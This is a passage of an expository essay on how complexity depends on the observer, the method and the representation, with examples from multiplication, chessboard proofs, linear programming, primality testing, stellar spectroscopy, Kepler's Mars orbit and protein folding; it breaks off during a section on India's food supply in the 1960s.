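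They also trained networks on records of chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the order reversed. Working out the position from the moves is routine, but inferring plausible moves from the position takes more knowledge of chess. With enough computing power, the second format gave more apparent noise and more learned structure. After some further training on judging which side was ahead, networks trained on the second format were clearly better at that task than the others, but about as good at chess puzzles. So even the format of a record can affect how complex it is for a particular learner and what the learner learns from it.

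### Logical depth

In 1988 Charles Bennett (not Michael Timothy Bennett, who argued that complexity is an illusion) defined the logical depth of an object as the number of steps that a program of nearly the shortest possible length takes to produce it. An object is deep if every such program runs for a long time.

Depth is meant to measure the work that went into an object. A record of coin tosses is shallow because the shortest program for it contains the results and prints them. A file of zeros is shallow too. A file of perfect chess moves would be deep if, as people believe, any short program that produces it must run a huge search.

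The generator's output is shallow because its short program is also fast. Depth measures the time needed to produce the object from its short description, while epiplexity and time-bounded entropy concern an observer who starts with the object and has limited time to make sense of it. The following table compares four one-gigabyte files.

| Contents of the file | Shortest description | Logical depth | For an observer with limited time |
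|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Very short | Low | Simple |
| Coin tosses | About eight billion bits | Low | Noise |
| Generator output, seed unknown | Under 10,500 bits | Low | Noise |
| Perfect chess moves for a regular list of positions | Short | Enormous, as far as anyone knows | Partly learnable |

Logical depth does not depend on the observer, which also limits its use. A file that baffles a student may be deep, or it may be shallow but hard to work backwards from, and logical depth treats these cases very differently. Finzi and colleagues object that depth, effective complexity and related measures do not allow for the observer's limited computing power. This objection is fair if the question is what somebody can learn, but not if it is how much computation an object's history required.

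### Measuring the same system more finely

Observers also have limited instruments. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, argue that using a different instrument can change even the type of computation needed to describe a system's behaviour.

Kolen and Pollack use the example of a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer divides the wheel's circle into left and right halves, checks the dot at regular intervals, and writes "r" when it is on the right and "l" when it is on the left. The dot spends equal time in each half, so a run of r's is followed by a run of l's of the same length, give or take one. A fast wheel might give rrrlll, and a slower one rrrrrrrlllllll. Kolen and Pollack treat each such pair of runs as a sentence, and the sentences from wheels of all speeds as a language.

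Linguists and computer scientists sort languages by the kind of machine needed to recognise them. A machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot recognise this language, because the runs can be any length and the machine can count only up to a limit. Recognising it takes a machine with a stack, a form of memory in which items can be added or removed only at the top. The machine adds an item for each r, removes one for each l, and checks that the two counts are equal or differ by one. Languages that such a machine can recognise are called context-free.

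If the observer now divides the circle into three regions, right, centre and left, the sentences become runs such as rrrccclll, with all three lengths equal or nearly so. One stack is no longer enough, because the machine uses up its plates matching the c's against the r's and has nothing left to check the l's against. The language now belongs to a higher class, called context-sensitive, even though the wheel is the same and the observer's record has only gained one region.

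Kolen and Pollack got the same result from a simulation of a single point whose speed drifted chaotically. They conclude that a physical system's computational complexity cannot be "an intrinsic, objective property", because it comes from the system and the measurement together. The number of states also depends on the measurement. A rock seen from across a field never seems to change, but at the level of atoms it constantly enters new states.

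The example proves that the complexity class depends on the record, but it also depends on the observer's other choices. A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different sentences with two regions and at most seven with three, few enough for a machine with a fixed memory to recognise. The higher classes appear only when the observer combines sentences from wheels of every speed. The context-sensitive language is also not much harder in practice, because anyone who can count can check three runs as easily as two. A higher complexity class means that a certain kind of machine cannot recognise the language, which may have little to do with how hard people find the system.

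The record also depends on the wheel. Once the observer has chosen two equal halves and a steady sampling rate, a steadily turning wheel must produce runs of nearly equal length. To get long runs of r's and short runs of l's from it, the observer would have to change the regions or the sampling.

### Limits that more time cannot remove

Limits on time and limits on instruments have different effects. Buono (2026), in *Observers, Symmetries, and the Hierarchy of Language Classes*, a preprint by an independent researcher, separates them by treating an observer as a function that turns each string into whatever the observer receives. One of his observers receives only the number of times each symbol occurs, so it gets the same information from 01 as from 10. Buono proves that a machine with this observer can recognise a language exactly when reordering the symbols of a string never affects whether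 the string belongs to the language. The machine can determine whether a string has more zeros than ones, but however powerful it is, it can't determine whether a string starts with a one, because it receives no information about the order of the symbols.

The person with the gigabyte and no seed can read every bit of the file, and with unlimited time could find the seed. Faster computers would help this person, at least in principle, but not the observer who cannot see order, who needs a better instrument.

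Buono also ranks observers, counting one as at least as powerful as another if everything the second receives can be worked out from what the first receives. Some pairs of observers can't be ranked this way. Suppose one observer receives only the length of a string, and another receives only whether the numbers of zeros and ones are odd or even. The first can tell 00 from 0000 but not 01 from 11, and the reverse is true of the second. There is therefore no answer to which of them has the simpler view of strings in general, although we can still say whether each can tell a particular pair apart, such as 01 and 11.

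### Whether relative means subjective

Several writers define complexity partly in terms of the observer. Rosen, like Casti with his ballpoint pen, tied complexity to the ways we can interact with a system. Bruce Edmonds, who studies complexity and social simulation, ties it to the language used to model a system, so a new modelling language can change how complex the system is. Standish (2005), in *The importance of the observer in science*, argues that the many definitions of complexity no longer contradict each other once we recognise an observer who attaches meaning to the data. Different measures then either suit different observers or are rough substitutes that are easier to calculate.

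Complexity depends on an observer's position, tools and task, but not on their opinion. If two people share all three and disagree about how complex something is, they can't both be right. Suppose that Anna and Ben both have the first half of the gigabyte file, the same laptop and no seed, and have to predict the bits that follow. Anna sees only noise and thinks the task is impossible, while Ben is sure that he has spotted a pattern. If the generator is secure, Ben will get about 500 of the next 1,000 bits right, however sure he feels. If he gets 600 right, he has almost certainly found a weakness in the generator, and Anna was wrong.

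Anyone who has the seed can predict every bit, but the bits remain unpredictable to an observer without it. Complexity, like speed, is relative to an observer. If we know the speeds of a car and a train relative to the road, we can work out the car's speed relative to the train. Complexity has conversion rules like this only in some cases. The invariance theorem provides one for programming languages, to within a constant. In Buono's ranking, if we know what a stronger observer receives, we can work out what a weaker one receives. No such conversion exists for his two unranked observers.

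The choice of observer and task can still be subjective, since it depends on people's interests. Nothing in a sheep's brain determines whether we should ask Ashby's butcher or his neurophysiologist how complex it is. Standish's idea that the observer attaches meaning to data applies to this choice, because somebody has to decide which differences count. Once they have decided, their preferences no longer affect the answer. Many arguments about whether something is "really" complex are probably between people who have chosen different tasks without saying so.

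The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen holds that complexity nevertheless has an objective core, which he describes in terms of distinct parts and the connections between them. A machine that contains every part and connection of another, and more besides, does seem more complex whoever is looking. But if complexity is measured by description length, removing connections can make a system more complex. If 1,000 people all know each other, they have 499,500 connections, and one sentence describes the whole network. If a coin toss then decides whether each connection is removed, only about half remain, but describing the new network takes about half a million bits.

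A smaller part of complexity is still objective. Giving an observer more time may shift the balance between structure and noise, as it did with rule 54, but Finzi and colleagues point out that it can never increase the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy, because every model available before is still available. So anything simple for an observer with little time, meaning that its total description is short, is also simple for an observer with more time and the same programming language. This helps to explain why people agree so readily about simple things. Something complex for one observer may still be simple for another who has more time, a better instrument or the seed.

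## How much of a problem's difficulty comes from the method

How long an observer needs to solve a problem also depends on the method. A travelling salesman with 15 cities to visit has about 87 billion possible routes, and the brute-force method checks all of them. Richard Bellman, and separately Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a faster method in 1962. Suppose the salesman has already visited seven cities. The best way to finish depends on where he is now and which cities are left, but not on the order in which he visited the earlier ones. So for each group of visited cities and each possible last stop, a computer can keep only the shortest route. This method solves the problem in fewer than 750,000 steps, each of which extends one stored route by one city, so the number of possible routes is a poor measure of the problem's difficulty.

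The computational complexity of a problem is the number of steps the best possible method needs to solve it. Once we settle what counts as a step, this number is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on who is solving the problem. But people usually know only how many steps the best method found so far takes, and that number falls as methods improve. A working method shows that the problem needs no more steps than that method takes. Proving that no faster method exists requires ruling out every possible one, including those nobody has thought of, and mathematicians have done this for relatively few problems.

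So anyone who mistakes the work the best known method takes for the work the problem requires can only err by overestimating. We can't infer from this how often people overestimate or by how much, since the best known method may already be the best possible.

### Multiplying with fewer products

Long multiplication, as taught in schools, multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two n-digit numbers require n² single-digit products. In the autumn of 1960, Kolmogorov held a seminar on cybernetics at Moscow University, where he conjectured that no method could do fundamentally better than about n² steps. According to *Multiplication is easier than you might think*, an article from the University of Seville's mathematics institute, he thought that somebody would already have found a better method if one existed, because the usual one was some 4,000 years old.

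Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, proved Kolmogorov wrong within a week, according to Scientific American. The method appeared in Karatsuba and Ofman's *Multiplication of many-digital numbers by automatic computers* (1962), which Kolmogorov presented to the journal.

Long multiplication of 47 × 86 takes four products (4 × 8, 4 × 6, 7 × 8 and 7 × 6), while Karatsuba's method takes three.

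1. Multiply the tens digits: 4 × 8 = 32.
2. Multiply the units digits: 7 × 6 = 42.
3. Add the digits of each number and multiply the sums: (4 + 7) × (8 + 6) = 11 × 14 = 154.
4. Subtract the first two products from the third: 154 − 32 − 42 = 80.
5. Put the parts in their places: 3,200 + 800 + 42 = 4,042.

Step 4 works because 11 × 14 is the sum of all four original products. Subtracting 32 and 42 leaves 4 × 6 + 7 × 8. Both of those products count tens, so we need only their sum.

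This saves nothing on numbers as short as 47 and 86, because 11 × 14 is harder than a product of single digits. The savings come from repeating the trick. To multiply two 1,024-digit numbers, split each into halves of 512 digits and treat the halves as the digits 4, 7, 8 and 6 were treated above. That leaves three products of 512-digit numbers, and each of them splits into three products of 256-digit numbers. After ten rounds of halving, only single digits are left. Long multiplication needs 4^10 = 1,048,576 digit products and Karatsuba's method needs 3^10 = 59,049, about 18 times fewer. (The sums in step 3 can be one digit too long for this count. Multiplying differences avoids the problem: (7 − 4) × (8 − 6) = 6, and 32 + 42 + 6 = 80.)

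Each time the numbers being multiplied double in length, the work grows about fourfold with long multiplication but only threefold with Karatsuba's method, or roughly as n^1.585 for n-digit numbers. For numbers of about a million digits, Karatsuba's method needs less than 1/300 as many digit products as long multiplication. But it needs more additions and subtractions, so long multiplication remains the better choice for short numbers.

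This helps to explain why Kolmogorov's argument failed. People had multiplied by hand for four thousand years, but they rarely had numbers long enough for the new method to help, so they had little reason to look for it. Karatsuba's discovery did not reduce the absolute complexity of multiplication, because n² steps had never been necessary. Mathematicians have since found even faster methods, and nobody knows whether the fastest of them is the best possible.

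### A chessboard without two corners

Sometimes changing how a problem is represented helps far more than finding a better way to calculate. In 1946 the philosopher Max Black asked whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, could cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are cut off. Trying layouts by hand is hopeless, because even the full board has 12,988,816 coverings, and someone who keeps failing with the cut board can't know whether the next attempt would have worked.

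Colouring the squares alternately black and white gives a short proof that 31 dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes always cover 31 of each. The proof is just as short for a board with a thousand squares on each side.

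The puzzle is the same on a plain white board. Colouring is a coarse-graining that reduces every layout to two numbers, which are enough for this question but not for every board. If you cut out both neighbours of a corner square and two squares of the other colour elsewhere, the colours balance, but no domino can cover the corner. General methods can quickly decide, for a board of any shape, whether its white squares can all be paired with neighbouring black ones, so covering boards with dominoes is not a hard problem for a computer that has one of these methods.

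### Long and short proofs of the same fact

In 1964 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the cut chessboard as a challenge for programs that prove theorems. Many such programs use a logical system called resolution, which works with statements of the form "this or that or that". Its one rule takes two statements, one containing a claim and the other its negation, and joins what remains when both are removed. For example, the domino on the top right corner must go either left (L) or down (D), so "L or D" is true. Let M be a vertical domino on the square to the left of the corner. L and M would overlap, so "not L or not M" is also true. Resolution combines the two into "D or not M". To prove that no covering exists, a program keeps combining statements until it reaches a contradiction.

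McCarthy suspected that this would be hard, and about 35 years later Dantchev and Riis proved him right in *“Planar” tautologies, hard for Resolution*. For a 2n × 2n board, the length of the shortest resolution proof grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed positive c. *On Resolution Complexity of Matching Principles* (Dantchev, 2002) describes the bound as tight, meaning that resolution proofs of about that length exist. The theorem covers every resolution proof, including those nobody has found, so no search method, however good, can find one shorter than the bound.

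*Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that Kissat, a standard solver, produces a proof of more than 65 million statements even for a board as small as 20 × 20.

Short proofs become possible if the program may also introduce abbreviations, new symbols that stand for combinations of old ones. Bryant and colleagues used them to build counters. The counters give each white square the value 1 and each black square the value 2, and keep only remainders after division by 3, so that 2 acts as −1. For each line between neighbouring columns, they add up the values of the left-hand squares of the dominoes that cross it. In any covering, this total must stay the same from one line to the next, because a vertical domino and a full column each add up to a multiple of 3. But the missing corner in the first column makes the total 2, while the missing corner in the last column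 requires it to be 1, so no covering exists. A program can check this version of the colouring argument one column at a time.

With these counters, the proofs stay below a million statements for boards up to 140 × 140. Bryant and colleagues then added lemmas, which let a proof establish a pattern once and reuse it, and this raised the limit to 384 × 384. From about that size on, the proof is shorter than the statement of the problem in logical form. They could also generate proofs for boards more than 1,000 squares wide, but could not check them all. Checking the proofs with lemmas became impractically slow for boards more than 420 squares wide.

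So the same fact has an exponentially long proof in one language and a short one in another. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, which limits how much a change of programming language can affect the length of a description, because resolution is not a programming language in that sense. It can't define new terms, and the theorem about chessboards shows how much longer that can make a proof.

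The length of the short proof also doesn't measure the work of finding it. People supplied the colouring argument and the counters. Heule, Kiesl and Biere note in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* that the argument rests on an abstraction that is hard for automated methods to discover. A person might struggle with the puzzle for an hour before thinking of the colours, even though the proof then takes only one line. A good representation replaces a long search through layouts with a search for an idea, and nobody can predict how long that will take.

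Once somebody has the idea, though, even a fact that adds no information can save a lot of time. Bryant and colleagues used a solver to try to colour a 9 × 9 board with nine colours, so that no two squares a queen's move apart shared a colour. The solver took 801 seconds to prove that this is impossible. Each row has nine squares that all need different colours, so every colour must appear in every row. The same is true of the columns and the two long diagonals. These facts follow from the rules, but when the researchers stated them explicitly, the solver finished in 0.26 seconds. On a 10 × 10 board with ten colours, it took 12.5 seconds with these facts and had not finished after an hour without them.

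### Linear programming

Suppose a bakery has limited flour and oven time, and wants to know how much bread and cake to make for the highest profit. On a graph of the two quantities, each limit is a straight line, so the possible plans form a polygon, and one of its corners is always a best plan. Linear programming generalizes this problem to any number of quantities and limits. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves from one corner to a neighbouring one as long as the profit improves.

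The simplex method was fast in practice from the start. Rinnooy Kan and Telgen write in *The complexity of linear programming* that it "has always been very successful from a practical point of view". But according to the lecture notes *The Ellipsoid Method*, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems in 1973 with n variables on which it visits all 2^n corners. With 50 variables, that is more than a quadrillion corners. At the time, nobody had a method guaranteed to run in polynomial time on every linear program.

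Few experts took this to mean that no such method existed. Bland, Goldfarb and Todd (1981), in a survey also called *The Ellipsoid Method*, recall that most researchers thought it very unlikely that linear programming was as hard as the travelling salesman problem, but could not prove that it was easier. In February 1979 Leonid Khachiyan, a Soviet mathematician then little known in the West, published a four-page paper that settled the question by adapting a method other Soviet mathematicians had developed for a wider class of problems.

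The method starts with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) large enough to contain a plan that satisfies all the limits, if one exists, and tests the plan at the centre. If that plan breaks a limit, any plan that satisfies them all must lie in one known half of the ellipsoid. The method discards the other half, draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains, and tests the new centre. Each ellipsoid is smaller than the last. Khachiyan proved that, if the limits are first loosened very slightly, then within a polynomial number of rounds the method either finds a solution or reaches an ellipsoid too small to contain one, which means there is none. To find the best plan, one can check whether a plan with a given profit exists, then raise or lower the profit and check again.

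*Revisiting “The Great Mathematical Sputnik of 1979”* (2026), an article from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, recounts that Dantzig told *Science* "I feel stupid that I didn't see it". He had looked for a polynomial method himself. *The Guardian* wrongly implied that Khachiyan had solved the travelling salesman problem.

The new method was disappointingly slow in practice, although many journalists had also assumed it would be faster. With 100 variables, each round reduces the ellipsoid's volume by only about half a per cent, so halving it takes around 140 rounds (calculated from the formulas given by Bland and colleagues).

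Bland and colleagues give two general reasons why a polynomial method can be slower than an exponential one. First, the polynomial guarantee covers the worst case, which for the simplex method may be rare or contrived. Second, the guarantee describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, and the problems people actually have may be too small for that growth to matter. For example, a method that takes n^10 steps is slower than one that takes 2^n steps for every n from 2 to 58. So in 1979 the best known worst-case bound for linear programming fell from exponential to polynomial, but the bakery's problem stayed about as easy as before.

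### Testing whether a number is prime

The obvious way to test whether a number is prime is to divide it by every whole number from 2 up to its square root. For a 1,000-digit number, that takes about 10^500 divisions. The ancient Greeks knew this method, and for a long time it was hard to see how anyone could test whether a number is prime without searching for factors in some way.

Mathematicians found much faster tests in the 1970s. They started from Fermat's little theorem: if N is prime and a is not a multiple of N, then a^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by N. A laptop can calculate this remainder by repeated squaring, which takes about 3,300 squarings and well under a second for a 1,000-digit number. A remainder other than 1 proves that N is not prime, without revealing its factors. But some numbers that aren't prime also leave remainder 1.

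*PRIMES is in P* (Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, 2004) describes earlier methods of testing whether a number is prime. Gary Miller found a polynomial-time test in 1975, but its correctness depended on an unproved hypothesis. Michael Rabin turned it into a test that needed no hypothesis but used random choices, and Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen found another random test. The random tests can make mistakes, but repeating them makes the chance of a mistake as small as needed. In 1983 Leonard Adleman, Carl Pomerance and Robert Rumely found an almost polynomial test that needed neither random choices nor unproved hypotheses. The exponent in its running time grows so slowly that going from a thousand digits to a million raises it by less than a third.

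In August 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, three computer scientists in India, announced a test that was polynomial, always correct and free of unproved assumptions. It uses a fact about expanding (X + 1)^N. If N is prime, every coefficient except the first and last is a multiple of N, and if N is not prime, at least one is not. For example:

- (X + 1)³ = X³ + 3X² + 3X + 1, and both middle coefficients are multiples of 3, so 3 is prime.
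- (X + 1)⁴ = X⁴ + 4X³ + 6X² + 4X + 1, and 6 is not a multiple of 4, so 4 is not prime.

Checking all the coefficients would take even longer than trial division, since there are N + 1 of them. Agrawal and colleagues instead add together all the coefficients whose powers of X leave the same remainder after division by a small number r, so there are only r sums to check. Some numbers that are not prime pass this easier check, so the test repeats it with X + 2, X + 3 and so on in place of X + 1. Agrawal and colleagues proved that a suitable r and a fairly small number of repetitions are always enough, once the test has ruled out a few special cases such as exact powers. The proof that the test is correct needs only simple algebra and is much less complex than the proofs behind several earlier tests.

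As with linear programming, people could already solve the problem in practice. The running time that Agrawal and colleagues guarantee for a 1,000-digit number is more than 10^26 steps, even ignoring constant factors, so people who need large primes still mostly use randomized tests. *Finding primes & proving primality*, an online guide, notes that these constants "make all of the difference" when someone is looking for primes in practice.

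Experts had not ruled out a fast primality test either. Anyone who accepted the hypothesis behind Miller's test already had reason to think that primality could be tested in polynomial time, and the 1983 test came very close to polynomial time without that hypothesis. Khachiyan and the three computer scientists confirmed what many of their colleagues expected, whereas Karatsuba refuted a conjecture by one of the leading mathematicians of the century. All three results improved the best known bound on the time needed to solve a problem, but only Karatsuba's clearly shows that experts had overestimated how hard the problem was.

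## Problems judged out of reach that were later solved

Outside mathematics, people who call a problem hopeless rarely have anything like a proof. They usually reason from the tools they know. The four cases below are the chemistry of the stars, the orbit of Mars, the shapes of proteins and the food supply of India. They are included because somebody made progress on them, so we can't use them to estimate how often such judgements are wrong, but they do show how people reach those judgements.

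### The chemistry of the stars

In *Cours de philosophie positive*, the French philosopher Auguste Comte in 1835 gave the chemistry of the stars as an example of something people could never find out. Hearnshaw (2010), in *Auguste Comte's Blunder*, translates the main claim as "we would never know how to study by any means their chemical composition". Comte was just as definite that people could never find out the stars' average temperatures.

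He argued that we can perceive the stars only by sight. An astronomer can measure angles and times by looking, and from these work out shapes, distances, sizes and movements. Chemists in 1835 mostly learned what a substance was made of by handling it and making it react, which nobody could do with a star.

Comte warned that anyone who tried to draw the limits of knowledge exactly would almost inevitably put them too near or too far away. Someone who knows no mathematics can't see how astronomers measure the distance to a planet, and someone who knows a little may accept the distances but deny that anyone could weigh the sun. Comte's rule was to treat a question as answerable if it ultimately depends on visual observation, and as unanswerable if it clearly needs some other kind of investigation. If neither was clear, he advised suspending judgement. The rule holds up fairly well, but Comte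 misapplied it because he was sure that chemistry needed more than visual observation.

There was already some evidence against Comte's view. Joseph Fraunhofer, a German optician, had studied the dark lines that appear when a prism spreads sunlight into a spectrum, and by 1823 he had shown that the spectra of bright stars differ. Hearnshaw thinks Comte had not read this work, but calls the error excusable. The lines were only a small clue because nobody knew what caused them. The stars also seemed extremely remote, and no astronomer published a measured distance to one until 1838.

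In Heidelberg in 1859 and 1860, the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff and the chemist Robert Bunsen worked out how to read spectral lines. In *Chemical Analysis by Observation of Spectra*, they describe melting a bead of a metal's salt onto a platinum wire, holding it in a hot, nearly colourless gas flame, and looking at the light through a prism. Each metal produced bright lines at its own fixed places in the spectrum, whichever compound they used and however hot the flame was.

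The method was very sensitive. Kirchhoff and Bunsen exploded three milligrams of sodium chlorate in the far corner of a 60-cubic-metre room, and within minutes the flame showed a strong yellow sodium line. They calculated that the eye could detect less than a three-millionth of a milligram of the salt.

The sun's spectrum has dark lines where the flames had bright ones. Kirchhoff had proved that a glowing gas produces dark lines in place of its bright ones if a strong enough source of continuous light shines through it. The sun's atmosphere has such a source behind it, so if dark lines in sunlight coincide with the bright lines of sodium in the laboratory, that atmosphere contains sodium. This opened to chemistry what Kirchhoff and Bunsen called a "hitherto completely closed region."

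Kirchhoff soon added iron, calcium, magnesium, nickel and chromium to the list of elements found in the sun. By 1864 William Huggins and William Miller had described the spectra of about 50 stars. They reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran, but had apparently misidentified the lines of four. Stanley (2010) writes in *Spectroscopy—So What?* that part of the excitement was that astronomers seemed to be doing what Comte had explicitly ruled out.

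Measuring how much of each element a star contains took far longer. The strength of a spectral line depends on temperature, pressure and the amount of the element, so astronomers needed atomic theory, laboratory measurements of thousands of lines and better spectrographs. In 1925 Cecilia Payne estimated the relative amounts of 18 elements in her doctoral thesis and found that hydrogen and helium were by far the most common. The astronomer Henry Norris Russell advised her to describe the hydrogen result as "almost certainly not real", but reached the same result himself four years later. Hearnshaw dates the first full analyses to the 1940s, about a century after Comte's claim.

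Astronomers still don't fully understand the sun. Amarsi and Grevesse (2026), in *Solar chemical composition*, give amounts for 58 elements from its spectrum and use other methods for most of the rest. But models of the sun's interior based on modern figures don't match the structure inferred from sound waves travelling through it. Amarsi and Grevesse doubt that adjusting the amounts of the elements alone could resolve the mismatch, and *Solar models with protosolar accretion and turbulent mixing* (2025) reports that no clear solution has emerged.

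### The orbit of Mars

In 1597 Nicolaus Ursus, mathematician to the Holy Roman Emperor, argued that astronomers' hypotheses were devices for calculating where the planets would appear, and that nobody should take them as true or false. If he was right, astronomy could not discover the actual path of Mars through space.

This was a reasonable position at the time. *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), a set of Tufts University course notes, describes three rival systems. Ptolemy put the earth at the centre, and Copernicus put the sun there. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had the sun circling the earth while the other planets circled the sun. Astronomers could convert one system into another mathematically, and the systems of Copernicus and Tycho seemed to predict exactly the same observations. None of the three matched the positions Tycho had measured.

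The shape of a planet's path had also seemed unimportant. Many astronomers had supposed that solid spheres carried the planets, and a planet's position followed from the turning of its spheres. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 18* (2025) quotes Kepler's translator William Donahue, who says the path became "a matter of great interest" once people doubted that the spheres were real. They doubted it partly because comets seemed to pass straight through the spheres.

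Historians have rejected the popular story that medieval astronomers kept Ptolemy's system going by adding more and more epicycles, small circles whose centres travel around larger circles, until it was ready to collapse. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, says the tale reached "its most bizarre heights" in an encyclopedia, and the educational website Counterbalance calls it "complete nonsense". Copernicus used epicycles too. *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside*, an online essay, quotes his early count of 34 circles for the whole system.

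Historians disagree about whether Ptolemy's astronomy was in crisis when Copernicus replaced it. According to Griffiths, in *Was There a Crisis Before the Copernican Revolution?*, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn thought Ptolemy's system was full of anomalies, while Gingerich thought the anomalies were a product of poor scholarship. Gingerich also pointed out that if inaccurate predictions made a crisis, astronomy was in nearly as much of a crisis after Copernicus. By 1600, though, Tycho's measurements had made the errors impossible to deny.

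Johannes Kepler worked on those measurements from 1601 to 1605, doing six-digit calculations by hand. He referred the motion of Mars to the sun itself, where Copernicus had used the centre of the earth's orbit. He also corrected a traditional adjustment to the observations that, according to the website Kepler's Discovery, had introduced errors of up to seven arcminutes. (An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full moon is about 30 arcminutes wide.)

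Kepler still could not make a circular orbit match Tycho's observations of Mars to better than about eight arcminutes. Ptolemy would have accepted that error, since he claimed an accuracy of only about ten arcminutes. But Tycho's best measurements were accurate to one or two, so Kepler concluded that the theory was wrong. He eventually replaced the circle with an ellipse that has the sun at one focus, a point to one side of the centre. Mars moves along it at a varying speed, so that a line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

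The ellipse is only about 0.4% narrower than it is long. But squashing a circle by that amount, while keeping the equal-areas rule, changes the direction from the sun to Mars by up to 7.5 arcminutes, which is almost the whole error.

Astronomers could have reduced the error without an ellipse, because enough circles on circles can approximate practically any repeating path. Kepler's description was much shorter, because the same two rules work for every planet with a few different numbers for each. The rules also point to the sun as the place to look for a cause.

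According to *Kepler's Differential Equations* (2011), Kepler was the first to attribute the orbits to a force from the sun, but he knew neither what the force was nor how forces affect motion. Isaac Newton described both in 1687. The ellipse is only an approximation of Mars's orbit, because the other planets also pull on Mars. There is also no simple formula that turns a date into a position on the ellipse, so astronomers calculate the position by successive approximation.

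### The shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. It folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does in the body. In a 1969 talk, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, explained why a protein could not find this shape by trying all the possibilities:

1. A chain of 150 amino acids has about 450 angles that can vary, 300 of them rotations along the chain and 150 of them in the side branches.
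2. Even if we distinguish angles only to about a tenth of a radian, or six degrees, there are some 10^300 possible shapes. The notes of the talk leave out the multiplication, but ten positions for each of the 300 rotations would give this number.
3. Proteins fold in a few seconds, so they can try at most about 10^8 shapes on the way.

The chemist Martin Karplus (1997) calculated how long it would take to search every possible shape of a chain of 100 amino acids. Assuming 10^70 shapes and a hundred-billionth of a second for each, the search would take 10^59 seconds, or about 10^52 years.

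The number of shapes depends heavily on the assumptions, and Encyclopedia.pub gives a range from 2^100 to 100^100 for a chain of 100. The conclusion holds even at the low end, because trying 2^100 shapes at Karplus's speed would take about 400 billion years, roughly 30 times the age of the universe.

Levinthal inferred that proteins don't search at random; he did not say that the problem was hopeless. He suggested that neighbouring parts of the chain quickly form small stable structures that guide the rest of the folding. His evidence included experiments on a bacterial enzyme that refolded fastest at 37°C and hardly at all at much higher temperatures, yet survived up to 90°C once folded. Mutant versions refolded only below 37°C but were just as heat-resistant once folded. So whether the enzyme could reach its final shape did not depend only on how stable that shape was. The slow step turned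 out to be the joining of the enzyme's two halves, so the experiments are better evidence of how proteins assemble than of how a single chain folds.

The number of possible shapes was more discouraging for anyone hoping to predict a protein's shape by computer, because a program that had to compare the energy of every one would never finish. Levinthal (1968), in *Are There Pathways for Protein Folding?*, described software that could only move a shape to the nearest low point in energy, so a person had to push and pull the molecule on a screen to try other possibilities. Determining a single protein's structure by X-ray crystallography, which works out the positions of atoms from how a crystal scatters X-rays, could take years. It was reasonable to expect prediction to remain out of reach for a long time.

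Theorists explained the speed of protein folding first. In *Levinthal's paradox*, Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992) used a simple mathematical model to show that a small energy penalty for wrong local arrangements, only a few times the energy of ordinary thermal jostling, cuts the search to a realistic time. Similarly, a combination lock with 100 dials of ten digits each has 10^100 combinations, but if each dial clicked at its correct digit, a thief could open the lock by trying at most 1,000 settings. In the model, correct arrangements are not permanent, but they last enough longer than wrong ones to make the search fast.

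This removed the paradox but did not show what shape a given protein would take. The breakthrough in predicting shapes came in 2020 at CASP14, the fourteenth round of a contest in which research groups predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 overall and 87 on the hardest group of proteins. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

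AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes using information that Levinthal's count leaves out, rather than by searching through his 10^300 possibilities. DeepMind had trained it on about 170,000 structures from a public archive that crystallographers and others had been filling since 1971. It also compared each protein with related proteins from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so amino acids that change together are probably close together.

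DeepMind and its partners have since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. In 2024 its researchers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins. In 2025 the assessors of single-protein predictions at CASP16 reported that predictions no longer got the overall fold wrong for any of their targets. So in 2026 a biologist can often get a good structure for an ordinary protein in minutes. Predictions are less reliable for some large complexes, for antibodies attached to their targets, for proteins that switch between shapes and for RNA.

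Biologists still only partly understand how proteins fold. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, but the steps of its calculation are not the steps the protein takes. In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate twelve small proteins folding, atom by atom. Most proteins are larger and fold more slowly, and many need help from other molecules in living cells. Biologists can therefore predict the final shape of a great many proteins without being able to explain how they reach it.

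### Feeding India

The agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. They proposed that the United States sort hungry countries as army doctors sort the wounded, and send no food to those beyond saving. They put India in that group. The biologist Paul Ehrlich endorsed their scheme in *The Population Bomb* (1968), which begins "The battle to feed all of humanity is over". He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and wrote that India "couldn't possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980".

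India's situation was alarming. The monsoon failed in 1965 and again in 1966, and the grain harvest fell from 89 million tonnes to 72 million in a single year. In 1966 the country imported about ten million tonnes of grain, most of it American. The population was about 500 million and growing by more than 2% a year. More fertiliser would not have solved the problem with existing crops, because heavily fertilised traditional wheat grew tall and fell over under the weight of its grain.

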